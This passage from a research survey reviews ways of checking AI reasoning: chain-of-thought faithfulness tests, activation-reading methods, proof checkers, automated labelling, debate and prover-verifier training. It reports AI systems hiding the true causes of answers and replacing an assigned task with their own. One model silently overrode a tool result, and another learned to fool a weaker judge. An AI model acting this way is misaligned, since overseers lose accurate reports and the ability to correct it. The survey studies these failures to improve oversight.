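| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 89.9% |

To get the extra answers right, the models needed something that writing made possible. The figures do not show which written steps the models used, or whether the steps a reader finds important are the ones that mattered.

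To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, researchers change the text and let the model continue. Suppose a model has to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and someone changes its first written step to "4 + 17 = 22". If the answer changes from 49 to 51, the model used that step. If it stays 49, the model either computed the sum elsewhere or noticed the error and corrected it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. *Lie to Me* also reports that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so one test can't certify a model's reasoning in general.

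### Hidden hints and reasons left out

Another way to test written reasoning is to plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use a black square as a hint in 31 multiple-choice questions for the model Qwen3-8B. The square marks the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, they remove the square and ask again. If the answer changes, the square influenced the model.

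Telling whether the hint mattered therefore requires comparing runs with and without it. A reader cannot tell from one transcript, because Qwen might have chosen the same wrong option anyway. An explanation such as "I chose B because the treaty was signed in 1848" can sound sincere and be historically accurate whether or not the hint changed the answer.

Testing with hints requires researchers to guess the cause of an answer in advance, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead looks for contradictions between a model's answers, such as "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", each with its own plausible argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

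A chain of thought can also mislead by omission, without containing a false reason. *Would this change your answer?* describes cases where the text omits an important part of the decision, so nobody could predict the model's action from it. *Lie to Me* reviews research that calls the relevant property monitorability, and notes that it varies sharply between model families.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured a related failure by testing whether three older models stayed faithful to a source document when the task required it. 65.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, and 96.7 per cent of those on safety and social topics, contained an argument that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning this in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases.

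Of the two failures, Claude's texts are easier to read, and they include a reason for departing from the instruction. But someone who reads only the reasoning sees a responsible argument about misinformation. She also needs the original instruction to notice that the model has replaced the task with a different one.

A chain of thought's clarity is poor evidence that it explains the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that about 21.7 per cent relied on them as explanations in ways that would fail if the text were unfaithful. It recommends testing faithfulness separately, but accepts that the text is still useful for communication and monitoring.

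Written steps can show that an answer is right even if they don't faithfully describe how the model found it. A reader can check that 4 + 17 is 21, that twice 21 is 42 and that 42 + 7 is 49, and so confirm the answer without knowing how the network computed it.

### Asking another model to read the activations

A model's own account may leave things out, so one alternative is to have a second model read its activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, a model has learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without writing it. Given that model's activations, the activation oracle identifies both the secret word and the goal.

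A secret word makes a good test because the researchers know the answer. Many other tests are weaker because activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so an oracle might partly reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model given only the input text matched or beat such systems on several standard tasks. A correct answer on those tasks reveals little about what the target network did with the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives the same confound as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

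The question itself can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names.

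### Text that has to rebuild an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore developed the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

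The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. If an activation lies 10 units from the average and its reconstruction lies 5 units from the activation, the fraction is about 1 − 5²/10² = 0.75. Guessing the average every time gives 0. The researchers reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. But they had first trained both parts on summaries of the preceding text, and that training alone gave 0.3 to 0.4. A large part of the score may therefore come from describing what the model has read.

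The training does not require the descriptions to be true. For a passage about Korean history, one description contained the false claim that the text referred to a particular historical work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

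They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which used other models and its own measures, found that unsupported details increased. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy near the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they used this reward throughout.

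Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains why good reconstruction is compatible with false details. Training never requires a description to rule out a similar but false one. Denamganaï tested one published autoencoder, with its reconstructor standing in for a human reader:

| Description compared with | How often the original description won |
|---|---|
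| A description of an activation from another conversation | 320 of 320 |
| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2% (chance is 50%) |

The second figure comes from 35 cases and is only one and a half standard errors above chance. The reconstructor also had an advantage over any person, because the test compared its output with the true activation. But Denamganaï treated the original descriptions as true, and some of them probably contained errors, which would make the test harder. The altered claims were only about the content of the conversation, which a person can look up, so the test does not cover claims about the model's plans or intentions.

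These descriptions can still contain more than the target model would report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to name an author's age group, an author's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of four to eight of its activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the descriptions do more than repeat the input. The descriptions were less informative about whether the misleading black square had influenced an answer. Scores on that task stopped improving after the first fifth of training, perhaps because an activation holds little information about what the answer would have been without the square.

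Length is also a problem. Each activation's description is about 500 tokens long, so a person would need roughly 26 hours to read the descriptions for one layer of a 1,000-token answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead read the descriptions for selected tokens, look for recurring themes and treat what they find as hypotheses.

### Editing the description to change the output

A more direct test is to edit a description and see whether the model behaves accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrot", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's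 own activation at that point. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, most of which ended in "mouse" or "house".

This is evidence that the description captured a plan, but the success rate was only about 50 per cent and some of the new lines were garbled. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this weakness. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit included no number for it to repeat.

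### How much of the computation has words?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged each direction over a thousand prompts so that it reflects the model's general tendency to use a word rather than the word's role in one sentence. Comparing an activation with all these directions gives a ranked list of words.

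For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Claude Opus 4.5 can also calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written steps. For this calculation, 21 reached the top of the list first, followed by 42 in later layers and 49 in layers after that.

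Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the word directions matter more than other ways of representing the same concept. For 90 two-step questions, they built a separate representation of the unspoken step and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. They then replaced each part with its counterpart from another concept.

| What they exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
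|---|---|
| The part made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word directions held at their original values | 6% |

The part with words therefore produced most of the effect, although it typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance. In activations generally, about 25 word directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance.

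The 10 per cent covers only what lies along the word directions. It doesn't measure how much of the computation a person could read about, because a small part of an activation can decide the answer, as the table shows. It is also consistent with the 60 to 80 per cent that natural language autoencoders reach. Their reconstructor is a language model, so it can read a description of the context and recompute much of what the description leaves out.

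The tasks that fail without those directions are a better guide. When the researchers removed the most active directions at every token, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero in the strongest version of the test. Performance on judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely fell. According to Anthropic, this part of the activations is not involved in most of what the model does. The removal also did less harm to arithmetic when the model wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that written intermediate results can replace those in the activations.

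One experiment shows especially clearly that a model can use information without representing it in the part of its computation that has words. The model continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke each line in about the right place. No numbers appeared in its word lists, and exchanging the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65.

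The method may miss some of that part because it covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. In the two-step questions, swapping an intermediate word worked 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lists are therefore good for suggesting which concepts to investigate, but they are weak evidence that an unlisted concept is absent.

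### From the sentence to the network

How much a reader can verify depends on what the sentence claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491. When a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve the problem with the tool, Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had already calculated 491 and relied on that result. One sentence can give this whole explanation: "The tool returned 492, but the model had already calculated 491 and gave that answer because of it."

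| Claim in the sentence | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| The tool returned 492 and the model answered 491 | The transcript |
| The model had calculated 491 before the tool replied | A measurement of its activations at an earlier token |
| It answered 491 because of that calculation | A change to those activations, followed by a new run |

Only the first claim can be checked by reading. For the second, the researchers found features for numbers ending in 91 that were active while the model read the problem. An attribution graph supported the third, but its arrows are estimates. A direct test would be to suppress the early 491 and see whether the model reports 492 instead.

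A reader can run a similar test on a written chain of thought, without access to the activations, by changing a step in the text and letting the model continue. This works only for steps that the model wrote down. If a black square caused the answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reader has to suspect the square before she can remove it.

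## Which parts of the checking can be handed to machines?

A program can remove thousands of suspected causes from a prompt, one at a time, in less time than a person needs to think of a few. Machines can also verify proofs, label features and generate arguments for and against an explanation. In each case, a person still has some material to read and has to trust the rest.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. One example is Coq, which mathematicians used to check a proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof can come from anyone, or from a language model, and if one line in a million is wrong, the checker rejects it. In checkers like Coq, a small part called the kernel does the final check, so a bug elsewhere in the software should not let a faulty proof through.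 A person still has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer that runs the kernel, which together are called the trusted base.

A human checker still has to read the statement and every definition in it. For the network with neurons P, Q and R, the statement is one line: for all numbers *a* and *b*, ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*) = |*a* − *b*|. The definitions of ReLU and absolute value each take one more line.

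The checker cannot detect a mistake in the statement being proved. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a model never reveals a password on prompts of fewer than 1,000 tokens, but types 0 instead of 1,000. No prompt has fewer than 0 tokens, so the statement is true of every model, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

Nobody knows how to write an exact statement of most of what people want to know about a language model. Gross and colleagues could prove how accurate their small transformers were because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. We have no such definition for "the model never helps anyone build a weapon", because it would have to sort all possible texts into those that help and those that don't. An engineer could define "helps" as whatever a second network classifies as help. The statement would then be exact, but it would contain the second network's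 weights, and the statement is the part a person is supposed to read.

The statement also has to specify which inputs it covers. If it covers every possible string of tokens, some meaningless string will probably make it false, but limiting it to ordinary requests requires someone to define "ordinary". Chips also round the result of each operation, so a theorem about exact numbers may fail for the rounded ones.

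### Labels for attribution graphs

Grouping the features of an attribution graph and naming the groups by hand can take one to two hours per graph. Anthropic's researchers did not manage to automate this step, but several teams published methods for it in 2026.

In the simplest method, from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), GPT-5 mini describes each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more or less likely. The model then uses these descriptions to group related features among the 50 most influential. Finally, it sorts the remaining features into these groups and merges or drops some groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

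Patel and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of the 100 graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the unstated middle step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, it missed features for that step that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

GPT-5 mini also saw the question, so it could work out the middle step itself and knew what to look for. The researchers ran a second test that does not have this weakness. Setting the features in these groups to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

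They also compared the automatic groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for the human groups, 81 per cent for automatic groups of roughly similar size and 22 per cent for random ones. It did equally well on human and automatic groups when it had to recognise texts that activate a group. Language models wrote all the descriptions, including those of the human groups, and also took the test, so the scores show that the groups make sense to a language model, not that they match the network's computation. For arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found that the labels were too coarse to capture structure other researchers had already identified.

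*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups neurons together if the same words in the prompt activate them and they raise and lower the same outputs. A language model labels each group, and a version of the simulation score measures how well another model can predict those words and outputs from the label. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an expert's labels and the automatic ones scored about the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77). For outputs, the automatic labels scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. But the automatic labels had an advantage, because each was the best of 20 attempts as measured by this same score.

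They then applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without intervention, Llama gave harmful advice in about 28 per cent of its answers.

| Automatic label of the group | Harmful answers with the group switched off | With the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
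| "medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |

The first label fits what happened, but the third implies the opposite. Switching off something that deflects unsafe requests should make harmful advice more common, and instead the harmful advice disappeared.

In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo group features using fixed rules based on how the features respond to a small set of test prompts. A person can read these rules but cannot read a language model's judgement. Birardi and Paulo tested their labels with 45,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and report that the labelled groups had the predicted effects in all four subject areas they tried.

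With any of these methods, the person reads the labels and the intervention results, and trusts that the program has not left out anything important. When Patel and colleagues gave their pipeline 50 features, it left about 23 outside any group.

A program can choose which graphs a person sees. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting the graphs were, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. Nobody read the other 990 graphs, so the experiment does not show how many interesting ones the filter missed.

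### Agents that run whole investigations

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent is a language model that can use tools and decide for itself what to do next. They gave it the components of six circuits that people had already analysed. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, designed experiments such as activation patching, and revised its view based on the results, using about 14 tool calls. A second language model then compared the agent's conclusions with the published ones.

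The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the published analyses. Overall, it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Agreement with a famous paper is therefore poor evidence that an agent can analyse a circuit nobody has studied.

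Disagreement between an agent's report and the published answer is also ambiguous, because either could be wrong. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent's report may therefore be more accurate than the published answer, but the researchers had to run another experiment to find this out.

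### Debate

If each summary covers four items, a tree of summaries for a model with 7 billion weights contains more than two billion summaries. A reader who follows one path through the tree reads only 17 of them. In a debate, an opponent chooses the path, which makes it far more informative.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, so that one can win only if the other loses. They illustrate it with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six:

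1. Alice has to split her claim, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob replies that the second part is false.
2. Alice says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second part again.
3. Alice says there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob picks the second part.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

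The judge only has to check that the parts add up and to test one number. Counting the primes below a million would take 20 rounds instead of four.

In the tree of summaries, Alice defends the summary at the top and shows the four below it. Bob either objects that these four do not support the top one or names one of the four that he considers false. If he names one, Alice shows the four items below it, and they continue until the judge can look up the last four weights herself. The judge checks at most 17 steps, or only the one Bob disputes if she relies on him to object to every bad step.

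Someone opening branches at random would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a particular summary at the bottom. Bob wins by reaching a false summary, so he will lead the judge to one if he can find one. The only evidence that the unopened summaries are true is that Bob did not choose them.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits to decide a dispute about a circuit of two-input logic gates. For a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value is wrong. The judge then reads that gate's number, its value and its two inputs.

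Applying debate directly to a network's arithmetic would only confirm a single output. To check an explanation, the debate has to be about the summaries, which are harder to judge. The theorem requires a function that Alice, Bob and the judge all know. A logic gate has a table of correct outputs, but there is no such table for deciding whether four English sentences support a fifth. Writing an exact statement for a proof checker is difficult for the same reason, but a debate can continue with an imprecise statement if the judge's decisions are reliable.

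The judge must also be able to trust whatever she looks up at the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin. Neural networks suit debate in this respect, because anyone with access to the model can read its weights and activations.

### When the opponent cannot find the error

The theorem also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. In practice, he may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits this into a million claims, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so at least one of the million claims is false. But to name one, he would have to find a factor, which could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice then wins if the rules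 require him to name a false claim.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and changes the rules to reduce it. Under the new rules, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability. Alice has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and if neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the example, Bob gives every range a small chance of containing a factor, and Alice cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong unless she finds a factor.

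These rules reject some true arguments. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her claims do not greatly change the conclusion. An argument that depends on 100 separate claims all being true is unstable, because small doubts about each claim add up. Explanations of networks may often be unstable, for example when large contributions nearly cancel and a small error in one changes the output.

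An earlier version of that paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, who are co-authors on the July 2026 version, found and repaired the error. Anyone who relies on theorems about debate therefore also relies on someone having checked the proofs.

### What happened when people judged debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

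| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, though in most settings the AI judges did not improve as people did. In the earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

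Presentation can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the evidence. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical manipulation may have less effect.

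Neither experiment tests the main idea behind the tree of summaries. The debates were short exchanges of arguments and did not narrow down to a step that the judge could look up. They also concerned facts and crimes, so they provide little evidence of how well people would judge disputes over a network's features.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. When a critic could respond, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy also rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training with the true answers. This worked only when the critic was limited to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, the critic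 wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues accept that the limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real error clearly.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the model that writes the text to make it easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a prover to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. They also sometimes had the prover write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and trained the verifier to catch these. As the models' training went on, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the honest prover's solutions. But a model trained only to be right solved more problems than one also trained to write solutions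 that were easy to check.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem and does not change during training, so it stays as accurate as before. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. The rewritten solutions appeared easier to follow, but the researchers have not yet measured this with human readers.

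If the person reading the rewritten solution can verify every step, she does not need to trust the solver or the translator. But she has verified only the answer. The training does not compare the text with the solver's activations, and the translator explains an answer it did not produce. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also had to decide only whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was not.

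For a mathematics problem, the answer may be all that matters. But someone who wants to know whether a model recommended a medicine because of the patient's symptoms or the manufacturer's name needs to check the computation, since the recommendation could be correct either way. Prover-verifier training could help with this only if the verifier rewarded explanations that correctly predict measurements, such as the effect of an ablation.

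### Does this only move the trust to another model?

One objection to machine checking is that a person who cannot understand one network gains little from a second network's judgment. This does not apply to proof checkers, because people can read their kernels. Arora and colleagues think that even if researchers fully reverse-engineer a network, they will need language models to translate the result into words, but that need is not evidence that the translations are accurate.

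A better reply is that the reader can often test what the second model produces. A language model wrote the "medication safety deflection" label, and an intervention showed that the label was misleading. That test did not depend on whether the labeller was careless, dishonest or unlucky. But testing protects the reader only against false claims that she or a trusted program tests. It does not protect her against omissions, because intervening on the labelled groups does not reveal a group that the labeller left out.

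Debate is supposed to expose omissions because the opponent gains by pointing them out, but both sides may miss the same ones. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single model played both roles, so neither side could point out an error that the model could not recognise. The model might also have a goal that leads it to omit the same thing in both roles. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy rose even when they instructed the model to behave badly, so training can override a bad instruction. A goal acquired in earlier training might be harder to override.

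The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four games between a supervisor and a stronger system. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

The person can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a person who questions a single model, and they depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If she misjudges 1 per cent of steps, independently, she judges all 17 steps on a path correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for an explanation with 100 steps. But an opponent who knows which mistakes she tends to make can lead her to a step where her error rate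 could be far higher than 1 per cent.
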